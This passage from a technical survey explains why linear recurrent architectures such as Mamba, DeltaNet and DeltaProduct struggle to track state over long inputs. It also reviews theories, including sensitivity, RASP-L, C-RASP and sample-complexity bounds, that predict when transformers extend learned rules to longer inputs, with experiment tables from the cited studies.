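The linear recurrent network in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments shared even more of what it learned across lengths than the LSTM did when it output each running sum as it read the input. But it computed a full transition matrix from every token, which would take a great deal of memory and computation in a large language model. Mamba and its relatives use restricted matrices that take less memory to store and less computation to multiply. Some of these restrictions prevent a model from representing simple step-by-step rules, and models without them still often fail to track the state on inputs longer than those in training.

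### Diagonal transitions share the transformer's limits

In the cheapest design, the transition matrix is diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others. If the state starts at zero, one entry after token *t* is

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} (a_{s+1}\, a_{s+2} \cdots a_t)\, b_s$$

where $a_r$ is the multiplier at token *r* and $b_s$ is what token *s* adds. This is a sum of products of ordinary numbers. Circuits can multiply or add a long list of numbers in a fixed number of stages, however long the list, so the chain of updates adds little computing power.

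Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, derive a limit on state tracking from two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. NC¹ contains all of these, plus any others that circuits of simpler gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Like transformers without chain of thought, models whose transition matrix is diagonal, or the same for every token, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is at least as hard as every problem in NC¹, so if one of these models could do it at every length, the two classes would be identical.

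The limit holds only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. It also depends on assumptions about numerical precision. Because it concerns sequences of unlimited length, a given model may still track five objects through 50 rearrangements.

Merrill and colleagues also tested a small change to the design that lets the whole transition matrix depend on the token. With this change, a single layer learned to combine rearrangements, as a non-linear recurrent network does.

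### Letting the state change sign

Parity is in TC⁰, so the complexity argument doesn't rule out computing it. Many state-space models still can't, for a more basic reason that doesn't depend on any conjecture.

The natural rule for parity starts with $h_0 = 1$ and sets $h_t = -h_{t-1}$ when the token is 1 and $h_t = h_{t-1}$ when it is 0. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes through −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final −1 means that the number of 1s is odd. The rule needs a multiplier of −1, but designers often restrict multipliers to between 0 and 1 so that they control how quickly the network forgets.

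Suppose each 1 multiplies the state by 0.9 and adds 1. On a long run of 1s, the state climbs towards 10. It is about 9.99973 after 100 ones and 9.99976 after 101, and the readout would have to give opposite answers for these two numbers. With a multiplier of exactly 1, the state counts the 1s instead, the method that failed in transformers on unfamiliar counts.

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) summarises the relevant proofs. Yash Sarrof and colleagues showed in 2024 that diagonal models with non-negative multipliers can't solve parity. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues extended the analysis to non-diagonal models in 2025, showing that parity requires a transition with at least one negative or non-real eigenvalue. Counting modulo 3, or any other number that isn't a power of two, requires a product of transitions with non-real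 eigenvalues, which correspond to rotations.

For DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, the repair is very simple. Its transition matrix, which is Gated DeltaNet's without the decay, is

$$A = I - \beta\, k k^\top$$

where the key *k* has length 1. It multiplies the part of the state along *k* by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged, so with β between 0 and 1 the layer can only keep, shrink or erase that part. If β can go up to 2, the factor 1 − β can reach −1, and the matrix becomes a mirror reflection, also called a Householder transformation. For example, with β = 2 and $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, a state with the entries *p* and *q* becomes

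$$A\,(p,\, q)^\top = (p,\, q)^\top - (p - q)\,(1,\, -1)^\top = (q,\, p)^\top$$

so the update swaps the two entries. One DeltaNet layer can therefore follow a shell game in which each token swaps two cups.

A token that moves several objects at once requires more than one reflection. DeltaProduct, which Julien Siems and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies several Householder transformations per token. Two reflections with mirrors 60 degrees apart make a 120-degree rotation, which is one step of a counter modulo 3. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so four transformations per token are enough to track five objects in one layer. Each additional transformation requires an extra state update.

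*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) extends Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrence in Kimi K3, so that it can rotate the state with only one Householder transformation per token. The extension allows β up to 2 and negative values in the gate, which has one value per dimension. The gate then supplies one of the rotation's two reflections, and the key supplies the other. In the standard version the gate can't be negative, so the eigenvalues of a transition are always real and no single transition can rotate the state. The researchers don't claim that their design is more efficient than DeltaProduct.

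The researchers trained one-layer versions on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements. On three objects, the version with both extensions tracked much longer sequences well. Versions with only one extension scored about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is the score of a model that knows only whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Such a model has to guess among three of the six arrangements, so it is right one third of the time, and

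$$\frac{1/3 - 1/6}{1 - 1/6} = 0.2$$

The same study has a clear example of a rule that a layer can represent but training doesn't find. One extended layer can track the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps, but a model trained in the standard way from random weights failed to learn this. A smaller model that started near a hand-built solution did learn it and extended it to longer sequences, although the two experiments also differed in architecture and training schedule.

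So far, the extra expressivity has made little difference to ordinary language tasks. Siems and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 54.06% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model with both extensions and 54.09% for one without them. The extended model did learn to use negative gates and rotations, mainly in its first two layers, but their function is unknown.

### Why small errors add up

A layer that can represent a counter modulo 3 still has to learn the right angle. Suppose that it stores the count as a point on a circle, at 0, 120 or 240 degrees, and that each step should rotate the point by 120 degrees. The readout picks the nearest of the three positions, so the decision boundaries are 60 degrees away from each. If the learned rotation is 120.1 degrees, the error grows by 0.1 degrees a step and reaches the boundary after

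$$60 / 0.1 = 600 \text{ steps}$$

On training sequences of up to 60 tokens, the error never exceeds 6 degrees. Every training answer is correct, so improving the angle would barely reduce the training loss. A counter modulo 6 would fail after 300 steps because its boundaries are only 30 degrees away.

This assumes that the errors all point the same way. Random errors with a typical size of 0.1 degrees would accumulate much more slowly because they would partly cancel, and their total would typically reach 60 degrees only after about 360,000 steps.

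A non-linear network can correct such errors at each update. Take the update $h \mapsto \tanh(3h)$, which has two stable values, about 0.995 and −0.995. If an error moves the state to 0.8, the next two updates bring it to 0.984 and then 0.9945. A linear update such as $h \mapsto 0.9h$ also shrinks errors, but it shrinks the gap between the two values at the same rate, so they eventually become indistinguishable.

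Chung and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for linear recurrences. Take a sequence of tokens that should leave every state unchanged, such as three steps of the counter. In a linear layer, its total effect is $F(h) = Ah + b$. If the layer represents state *g* by the vector $c_g$ and tracks perfectly, then $F(c_g) = c_g$ for every *g*. Subtracting this equation for two states gives

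$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}$$

so *A* changes nothing along the directions that separate the states. An error δ in one of those directions comes back as exactly δ. The layer can't shrink it without also shrinking the differences it needs to tell the states apart.

### How far trained models get

The theorem doesn't imply that a linear model fails at any particular length, because a model with tiny errors could stay accurate over a long sequence. To find out how long, Chung and colleagues trained recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and tested them on sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens. The models had to report the current state after every token.

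The table shows the longest length at which accuracy was at least 90%, for the best of 81 runs. The first figure in each cell is for one layer and the second for two. A dash means the model didn't learn the training sequences, and 60 means it learned them but failed at length 100.

| Model | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Rearrangements of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | | | |
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
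| Mamba with negative multipliers | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 (complex multipliers) | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM (rotations only) | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Simplified AUSSM | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Gated DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet-2 and Kimi Delta Attention (same results) | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
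| Full matrix, the same for every token | – / 100 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Full matrix with a gate that depends on the token | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| **Non-linear** | | | |
| Simple recurrent network with tanh | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Network with a gate that depends on the state | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| **Transformer** | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | – / – |

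Both non-linear networks reached 1,000 on every task, and at their best settings they did so with all three seeds. Most linear models also got further than the transformer, so they keep part of the recurrent advantage. But their range varies widely and doesn't match what their expressivity would suggest. Mamba-3, for example, can represent rotations with its complex multipliers, but it reached only 100 on addition modulo 6.

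Success on parity is weak evidence of robust state tracking. Parity has only two states, so the readout tolerates large errors, and each 1 in the input reverses the sign of any existing error along with the state. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues passed every parity test, but on addition modulo 6 it failed beyond length 100, even with two layers.

The two-layer network with a full matrix and a gate had the best result of the linear networks on rearrangements, 1,000, but this was partly luck. With the same settings, its average over three seeds was 467, with a standard deviation of 462.

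The researchers also checked whether accumulated error accounts for these failures. At each step, they divided the typical spread of the vectors representing one state by the smallest distance between two states. Once this ratio passes one half, a typical vector may be closer to the wrong state than to its own. Across 107 runs on three objects, the step at which the ratio crossed one half had a correlation of 0.87 with the longest length passed, both on logarithmic scales. The failures came somewhat later, at a ratio of about 1.

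This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't yet let us forecast failure. Finding the crossing point meant running each model on sequences far longer than those in training, and we could measure its accuracy directly on those same sequences. The theory also gives a formula for the crossing point based on the average error per step, but Chung and colleagues note that nobody can recover that average from a trained model.

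Very little non-linearity is enough to fix the problem in these small models. Replacing tanh with other simple functions, such as taking the larger of two numbers, also kept accuracy at 90% or more at length 1,000. Rescaling the whole state to a fixed size at each step did not work, probably because it treats all directions almost alike.

The matrix-shaped states of modern linear models can also have a non-linear update. The recurrence of Mishra and colleagues is

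$$H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1 - f_t)\tanh(H_{t-1}W + k_t v_t^\top)$$

where $H_t$ is the state, *W* is a learned matrix and $f_t$ is a forget gate computed from the current token. They report perfect tracking of three objects on sequences longer than those in training, much like older non-linear networks and well ahead of diagonal linear ones. These layers can't process positions in parallel, so the researchers suggest using only a few of them. Replacing one recurrent layer in a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention cost at most 6% of training speed for texts of 16,000 tokens.

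### Does training itself damage the solution?

The angle example assumes that the layer never learns quite the right rotation. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, proposes a different cause for one family of models. A DeltaProduct-style layer updates its state by

$$h_t = R_m(x_t) \cdots R_1(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + b_t$$

where each *R* is a reflection and $b_t$ is a vector that the current token adds. On state-tracking tasks, the reflections can do all the work. Howe trained models with and without $b_t$ on sequences of 32 tokens and tested them at position 512. In a third condition, he trained models with $b_t$ and then set it to zero, without any further training.

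The table gives the median accuracy (%) over five seeds, with the fewest reflections the models needed to learn each task. In the tasks with objects, the model outputs the position of one marked object.

| Task | Chance | With $b_t$ | Trained without $b_t$ | $b_t$ removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition modulo 3 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| Four objects | 25 | 26 | 100 | 99 |
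| Five objects, even rearrangements only | 20 | 22 | 100 | 100 |
| Five objects | 20 | 20 | 100 | 99 |

The last column shows that, on every task except addition modulo 3, models that scored at chance on long sequences had learned the correct reflections, but the added vector was hiding them. Removing the vector restored accuracy in 18 of 20 runs. Howe reports that he had predicted the models would need the vector even at the training length, and that this prediction failed.

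Howe also started some models from an exact solution in which $b_t$ was zero. Training made $b_t$ grow, and accuracy at position 512 fell to 50% on parity and 23% on five objects. He suggests that more confident outputs lower the training loss, and that a larger state can produce them. Reflections can't change the length of a vector, so the state can only grow by adding $b_t$.

Other groups need to replicate these results before anyone relies on them, because they come from a single-author preprint that tested one family of small models with one optimiser and five seeds per setting. When the model had more reflections than necessary, removing the vector fixed only one or two of the five parity runs. Howe notes that a different linear architecture tracks five objects exactly even with an added vector. This fix also doesn't work for language models, where the vector brings in the content of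 the text.

The models failed at addition modulo 3 even without the added vector. With four reflections per token, their median accuracy fell to zero. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so a median of zero suggests that the state had rotated steadily past the boundary, as in the angle example.

A third explanation, from a 2025 paper by Ricardo Buitrago Ruiz and Albert Gu as Howe summarises it, is that models fail on longer inputs because they reach states they never visited in training. After 500 tokens, the state may be larger than any that 32 tokens can produce, and training has not adjusted the readout for it. On this account, the failure comes partly from a gap in the training data.

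Howe argues that this can't explain his results, because the models that started from an exact solution began with the same reachable states whether or not they had the added vector. But the two explanations are compatible. On long inputs, growth in the added vector could push the state to values not seen in training, while remaining harmless at training lengths.

### Tracking variables in code

In most of these experiments, the model receives the correct state after every token, but in the text that language models learn from, states appear only now and then. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, made the task more like language modelling by writing it as Python sessions and having the model predict the next token. In each session, commands rearrange the values of five variables, and an occasional print statement reveals part of the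 result.

The experiment compared three models with 280 million parameters each: a transformer, a DeltaNet with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and a DeltaNet with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with at most eight commands between print statements. Only the DeltaNet that allowed negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables reliably, and with all five seeds it continued to do so in sessions of 128 commands with a print statement every 16 commands. The two DeltaNets differ only in the range of β, so comparing them isolates the effect of the eigenvalues unusually well.

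The trained model used its negative eigenvalues as theory predicts. Each layer runs several recurrences, called heads, in parallel. One head in layer 12 set β close to 2 for most tokens. Restricting that head's eigenvalues to between 0 and 1 caused the model to make many more errors, while restricting any other head in that layer had no effect.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on similar sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, the model needed frequent print statements and got worse as they became rarer. When each command could rearrange all five variables, it failed to learn the task if there were any gaps between print statements. Pretraining on ordinary text didn't make up for the architecture's difficulty with this task, at least at this size.

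Real programs add a complication, because a reader often can't tell what a command did. Suppose that a program swaps *a* and *b* only if a random number is below one half. The best a model can do is to give each order a probability of 1/2. If a later print statement shows that *a* still has its old value, the model should rule out the swapped order and raise the other probability to 1:

$$(\tfrac12, \tfrac12) \;\to\; (\tfrac12, 0) \;\to\; (1, 0)$$

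A linear update can perform the first step, which multiplies one entry by zero, but not the second, which divides by the sum of the entries. Without that division, the remaining number halves each time the program repeats the random swap and prints the result. After 50 rounds it is about 10⁻¹⁵, so a small error elsewhere in the state could swamp it. Siems and colleagues prove that if such probabilities are stored in the natural linear way, the stored values shrink exponentially on some sequences. They also find that linear recurrent networks can do worse than non-linear ones on tasks of this kind.

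## Can theory predict which tasks a transformer will extend to longer inputs?

Transformers usually can't extend parity to longer inputs, but they can learn majority (whether a string has more a's than b's) from short strings and then answer correctly on much longer ones. A model could solve either task by counting symbols, so it isn't obvious why parity is so much harder. Several research groups have looked for a property of a task that predicts, before training, whether a transformer will extend it.

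### Sensitivity to single tokens

The sensitivity of a function at some input is the number of single-token changes that alter the answer. For strings of bits,

$$s(f, x) = \#\{\, i : f(x^{(i)}) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the string *x* with bit *i* flipped. Parity of *n* bits has sensitivity *n* at every input, the highest possible value, because any flip turns odd into even or back. "Report the first bit" has sensitivity 1. Majority lies in between. With 101 bits, one flip can matter only if the string has 50 or 51 ones. About 16% of random strings do, and 51 different flips would then change the answer, so the average sensitivity is about 8.

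*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra et al., 2022) gave empirical evidence that transformers prefer functions with low sensitivity. One possible reason is the way attention combines tokens. If a layer spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, flipping one bit moves the average by only 0.001. To compute parity, the rest of the network has to turn that difference into the opposite answer for every possible number of 1s, which requires very finely balanced weights.

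Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. Such minima take up little volume in weight space, so training is less likely to reach them. In their experiments, the loss landscape for parity became steeper as inputs got longer, while the landscape for majority showed no significant change. Earlier proofs had shown that a simplified form of attention can't represent parity, but ordinary softmax attention can, so those proofs didn't explain why transformers have difficulty learning it.

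Small design choices still affect what a transformer learns. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by David Chiang and Peter Cholak in which layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network, had a big effect on whether transformers learned sensitive functions.

Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee success on longer inputs, however. One example is the task of deciding whether the last letter other than e is a b, in strings of a's, b's and e's. This amounts to a memory cell that a's and b's overwrite and e's leave unchanged. In a long random string, changing one letter can affect the answer only at that last letter or in the e's after it, which is about 1.5 positions on average. Yet transformers fail to extend this task reliably, as experiments described below show. Predicting length generalisation therefore requires a criterion that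 more closely matches what transformers can compute in the same way at every length.

### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed measuring a task's simplicity by the length of a program that solves it using a transformer's own operations. They started from RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose programs translate into transformer weights. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L (the L stands for "learnable"), also excludes operations that a transformer could represent but would have difficulty learning. For example, a program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but it may not divide a position by two.

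The conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs on an algorithmic task if a single transformer can represent the rule for all lengths, the rule has a simple RASP-L program, and the training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on other inputs. For example, transformers that learned to count from one number to another generalised to longer sequences when their training sequences had many different lengths, but not at all when these were all the same length.

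Zhou and colleagues tested seven tasks:

| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
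| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string made of two symbols | None found | Failure |
| Add decimal numbers | None found | Chance level from five tokens beyond the training length |
| Parity | None found | Chance level from five tokens beyond the training length |

A small difference between the two copying tasks changes how the model can solve them. If no token repeats, the model can look up its last output token in the original string and copy the token that follows it. If the string uses only two symbols, this search finds many matches, so the model has to keep track of exact positions instead.

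The researchers chose the seven tasks themselves, and the outcomes of several were already known, so the results aren't strong evidence for the conjecture. The experiments in which they changed a task's format are better evidence. For parity, they put a distinct label in front of each bit and had the model write the label of each 1 followed by the running parity. This version has a short RASP-L program, and most runs solved 50-bit strings perfectly after training on strings of more than 35 bits. The labels give the model a way to find the right input at each step, which Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers lacked. For addition, similar labels let the model handle longer inputs, even with long chains of carries, if it wrote the last digit of the answer first. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on a carry from the other end, and the model failed on long chains of carries unless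 training included many of them.

The researchers also made the task of finding the most frequent symbol harder by having the model write out intermediate results in a format that seems natural to people but has no short RASP-L program. Accuracy on longer strings fell. This result is especially useful because most people would have predicted the opposite.

The conjecture has two weaknesses. RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so nobody can prove that a task has no program, and failing to find one may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. The link between short programs and learning is also unproven. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that large transformers with random weights tend to mix many computations chaotically, so training won't necessarily find a short program easily even if one exists.

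### C-RASP: programs that count

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with a language that is precise enough for proofs. In C-RASP, a program can check which symbol stands at a position, count the earlier positions where some condition holds, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". The last line, evaluated at the end of the string, gives the answer. This is a program for majority:

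$$
\begin{aligned}
C_a(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_a(j) \\
C_b(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_b(j) \\
M(i) &:= C_b(i) + 1 \le C_a(i)
\end{aligned}
$$

$Q_a(j)$ is true if position *j* holds an a, so $C_a(i)$ is the number of a's up to position *i*. The string "abbaa" has 3 a's and 2 b's, so *M* is true at the end. An attention layer that weights all tokens equally gives the proportions 3/5 and 2/5 instead of the counts. Comparing the proportions gives the same answer as comparing the counts, because the two proportions have the same denominator. The same weights therefore work for a string of any length.

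Parity has no such program, and for the version above, which has no information about positions, the proof is short. Run any program on a long string of a's:

1. The basic checks give the same result at every position, since every symbol is an a.
2. If a condition is constant from some position on, its count from there on either stays the same or grows by exactly one per token.
3. Sums and differences of such counts eventually grow (or shrink) at a constant rate.
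4. A comparison between two quantities of this kind can change only a limited number of times before it settles for good.

Applying the same argument to each line of the program in turn shows that its final answer also stops changing once the input is long enough. The correct answer for parity keeps alternating between odd and even, so every program must give a wrong answer at some length.

Because transformers usually have position encodings, Huang and colleagues also define a version of C-RASP that can check whether a position falls at a regular interval, such as every second token, and what is a fixed short distance away. Programs in this version can tell whether a string of a's has even length by checking whether its last position is even. They still cannot compute parity, because b's can separate the a's by arbitrary amounts, and the regular intervals then give no information about how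 many a's there are. Neither version can solve the memory-cell task, because counts give the number of earlier a's and b's but not which came last.

Liu and colleagues' shortcut solutions, described earlier, rely on wrap-around counters and memory cells, which C-RASP cannot express. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect transformers to extend those solutions to longer inputs.

### What the guarantee assumes about training

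Huang and colleagues prove that length generalisation eventually occurs for every task with a C-RASP program, but for an idealised learner. They consider transformers with room for *n* tokens that learn from inputs of up to *n*/2 tokens. For some threshold $N_0$, every such transformer with *n* above $N_0$ is correct on all inputs of up to *n* tokens. The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The learner sees the correct output for every possible input up to length *n*/2 and reproduces all of them exactly.
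- Among the transformers that do this, it picks one that is almost as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a penalty for attention between distant positions.
- The transformer's internal computation doesn't depend on where in its context window the input starts.

Huang and colleagues introduce a "limit transformer" to compare transformers of different sizes. This mathematical object represents one algorithm at all input lengths, and it can use positions only in the two ways above. If a task has a limit transformer, the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong candidate fails at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure for every wrong candidate, only correct algorithms remain.

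Ordinary training runs gradient descent on a sample of inputs and isn't guaranteed to find the simplest solution. Huang and colleagues argue that standard initial weights tend to keep the last penalty small, so this penalty may reflect a real bias of transformers. They leave the effects of gradient descent and limited data to future work.

They also show that some tasks have no limit transformer. Suppose Alice holds the first half of the input and Bob the second half. If a task has a limit transformer, Bob can complete the computation on his half after receiving about *C* log *N* bits from Alice, where *N* is the length of her half and *C* is a constant. If *C* is 100, that is about 2,000 bits for a million symbols. Copying an arbitrary string of a million bits would require Alice to send all million bits, so no limit transformer can do it. No limit transformer can add long numbers either,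 for the same reason.

### How well do the predictions hold up?

Huang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. For formal languages, they counted an answer as correct only if the model's prediction was right at every token. They chose settings that worked well up to length 100, so only the 101 to 150 range tests the models on lengths that weren't used to choose the settings.

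Of the 17 regular languages tested (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise), 13 have C-RASP programs and the other four provably have none. Transformers extended the 13 to longer inputs but failed on the other four, which include the memory-cell task. Results on eight algorithmic tasks, such as copying with and without repetition, also matched the predictions. Classes from circuit complexity, including TC⁰, were much worse predictors because they contain many tasks that transformers fail to extend. In earlier work, LSTMs did well on all 17 languages, so the transformers' failures aren't simply due to the tasks being hard.

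*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a test that a computer can run before any training. The test decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program without positional information. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, an algebraic description of what its automaton does.

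The procedure can distinguish between two very similar languages. Strings in the first consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in the second consist of ab and aabb. In the second language, there is one more a than b after both "a" and "aab", but another a may follow only "a". Counting how often earlier blocks reached each stage doesn't help, because the short block ab skips the later stages and the differences between the totals can keep growing. In the first language, every block that starts with b passes through the same stages, so the totals never differ by more than one and can be used to identify the current stage. Only the first language has a C-RASP program, and transformers performed very differently on the two.

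The researchers tested 125 regular languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. Transformers kept near-perfect accuracy well beyond the training range on languages that can be defined in C-RASP, but on the others accuracy typically collapsed soon after length 50. The same pattern held with ten times as much training data, and on 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

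The failures are stronger evidence than the successes because the model selection favoured generalisation to longer inputs. For each language, the model size and learning rate were chosen for the best accuracy on the longest test strings, among settings that fitted the training lengths perfectly. Up to 1,000 random starts were then tried to find five that also fitted, and the main results show the best of these. A success therefore means that some transformer of this type extends the rule, while a failure means that even this search didn't find one. Averages over the five starts show the same failures outside C-RASP.

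The models also had no position encodings, and a separator token between symbols prevented them from relying on the most recent symbol alone. Both choices match the theory but differ from ordinary language models. However, Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell found in 2025 that transformers consistently failed outside a class of languages smaller than C-RASP, namely those whose automata never return to a state after leaving it. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages inside C-RASP but outside this smaller class, and trained models to classify strings rather than predict each next step. Nobody has yet shown which difference explains the disagreement.

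### How long do the training strings need to be?

The guarantee holds above some threshold $N_0$, but the theorem doesn't give its value. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program in general, even when counts are nested only two deep.

Their proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as *x* · *y* = *z*. For any system of such equations, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of certain letters in it solve the system, so the program rejects every string if there is no solution. Suppose a learner has to distinguish this program from one that always rejects. Both programs reject every string too short to represent a solution, so the learner needs training strings at least as long as the shortest string that represents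 one. A formula for the sufficient training length would therefore limit how far a computer had to search for solutions, so it could decide whether any such system has one. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this.

This is a worst case over all programs of a given size, so familiar tasks may not need very long training strings. Thomas Chen and colleagues had already found a computable bound in 2025 for programs without nested counts. Under that bound, majority needs training strings only up to a length quadratic in the program's largest constant. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues add a bound for C-RASP₊, a fragment that can compare sums of counts with fixed numbers but can't subtract one count from another. C-RASP₊ is equivalent to transformers with fixed numerical precision. For this fragment, training strings of length exponential in the program's size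 are enough, and some programs need at least one string that long.

A restricted version of parity, the language of strings with an even number of a's and at most *k* a's in total, seems to contradict the theory. For any fixed *k*, this language has a C-RASP program that lists the allowed counts (zero, two, four, and so on), so transformers should be able to extend it to longer strings. In experiments, however, they fail even for moderate values such as *k* = 50.

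Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, try to resolve this by asking how many training strings the learner needs. For C-RASP₊ and for programs without nested counts, they reduce the known upper bound on this number from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. The program for restricted parity has a separate clause for each allowed count, so its size grows with *k* and its bound is exponential in *k*. A program that checks for more than *k* a's only needs to contain the number *k*, which has about log *k* digits, so its bound is polynomial in *k*.

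Transformers' performance fits this distinction. On the task of checking for more than *k* a's, with *k* from 2 to 64, their accuracy stayed at or above 93.8% on strings two to three times the training length. They failed on restricted parity at moderate *k*. However, an upper bound shows how many examples are enough, not how many are necessary, so it can't by itself explain a failure. Some of the older evidence also has the simpler problem that parity and its version restricted to 50 a's are the same task on strings of at most 50 symbols, so training data of that length can't distinguish the two.

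### A few long strings or many short ones?

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, analyse the number and length of training strings together, for transformers with fixed precision and no position encodings. The target rule is itself a small transformer, and the learner picks at random from a larger transformer's weight settings that fit all the training examples. This favours functions that many settings produce, much like the random sampling of Mingard and colleagues.

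With fixed precision, the difference between the learned model and the target behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. If the two disagree on any string at all, a string of length at most *C* is enough to reveal it, where *C* depends on the sizes of the two transformers. In a random string, each new symbol moves this automaton forward with a probability of at least 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of different symbols, until it reaches a state that it can't leave. For *N* training strings of length up to *K*, the error rate on strings of any greater length is then, with high probability, at most

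$$\epsilon \le \frac{\rho B}{N \cdot a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big]$$

Here *B* grows with the sizes of the transformers, ρ is *s*/(*s* − 1), and $a_C(K)$ is the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* trials that each succeed with probability 1/*s*. For example, take two symbols and *C* = 20:

| Training length *K* | $a_C(K)$ | Training strings needed, relative to *K* = 80 |
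|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | No guarantee |
| 20 | About 0.000001 | About 1,000,000 times as many |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 times as many |
| 80 | Almost 1 | 1 |

Doubling the length of the training strings from 20 to 40 reduces the number required by a factor of about 590,000, while doubling it again reduces the number by less than half. Short strings rarely reach the point where a wrong rule's output differs from the correct one, so most of them add no information. Henry and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for some families of tasks, so the trade-off isn't just a product of a loose proof. Their experiments agree with it. For the same total number of training tokens, longer strings could give much better accuracy on test strings five times the training length.

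The advice to include some long examples is practical, but the formula can't be used to determine how long they should be for a large model. One of the two available estimates of *C* grows exponentially with the dimension of an attention head, and exceeds 10^150 with 8-bit numbers and 64-dimensional heads. The other depends on the number of different symbols, and is also astronomically large for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

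### How chain of thought changes the predictions

Parity has a C-RASP program when the model can write intermediate steps. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model alternates between writing E for even and O for odd, starting with E, until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes E, O, E, O, and the final O is the answer. At each step the program only has to compare two counts and check which token came last, so it never needs to find a particular bit.

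Earlier work had shown that, with unlimited chain of thought, some setting of a transformer's weights can carry out any computation. Kraus and colleagues show that this result doesn't extend to length generalisation. If C-RASP can generate a chain of thought for a task using a fixed set of symbols, the task lies in TC⁰, as it must without chain of thought. On tasks outside TC⁰, which probably include tracking five objects, the idealised learner will keep failing at some longer test lengths, however long its training inputs become.

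Simulating a general computer is difficult because the model has to find an arbitrary place in its memory and then find the most recent value written there. The first operation resembles copying with repeated tokens, and the second is the memory-cell task.

Kraus and colleagues avoid the first problem by giving every memory location its own token, which they call a signpost. To avoid the second, the model records changes instead of values. Suppose that location 17 starts at 0 and the chain of thought contains these entries:

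- 17: from 0 to 1
- 17: from 1 to 0
- 17: from 0 to 1

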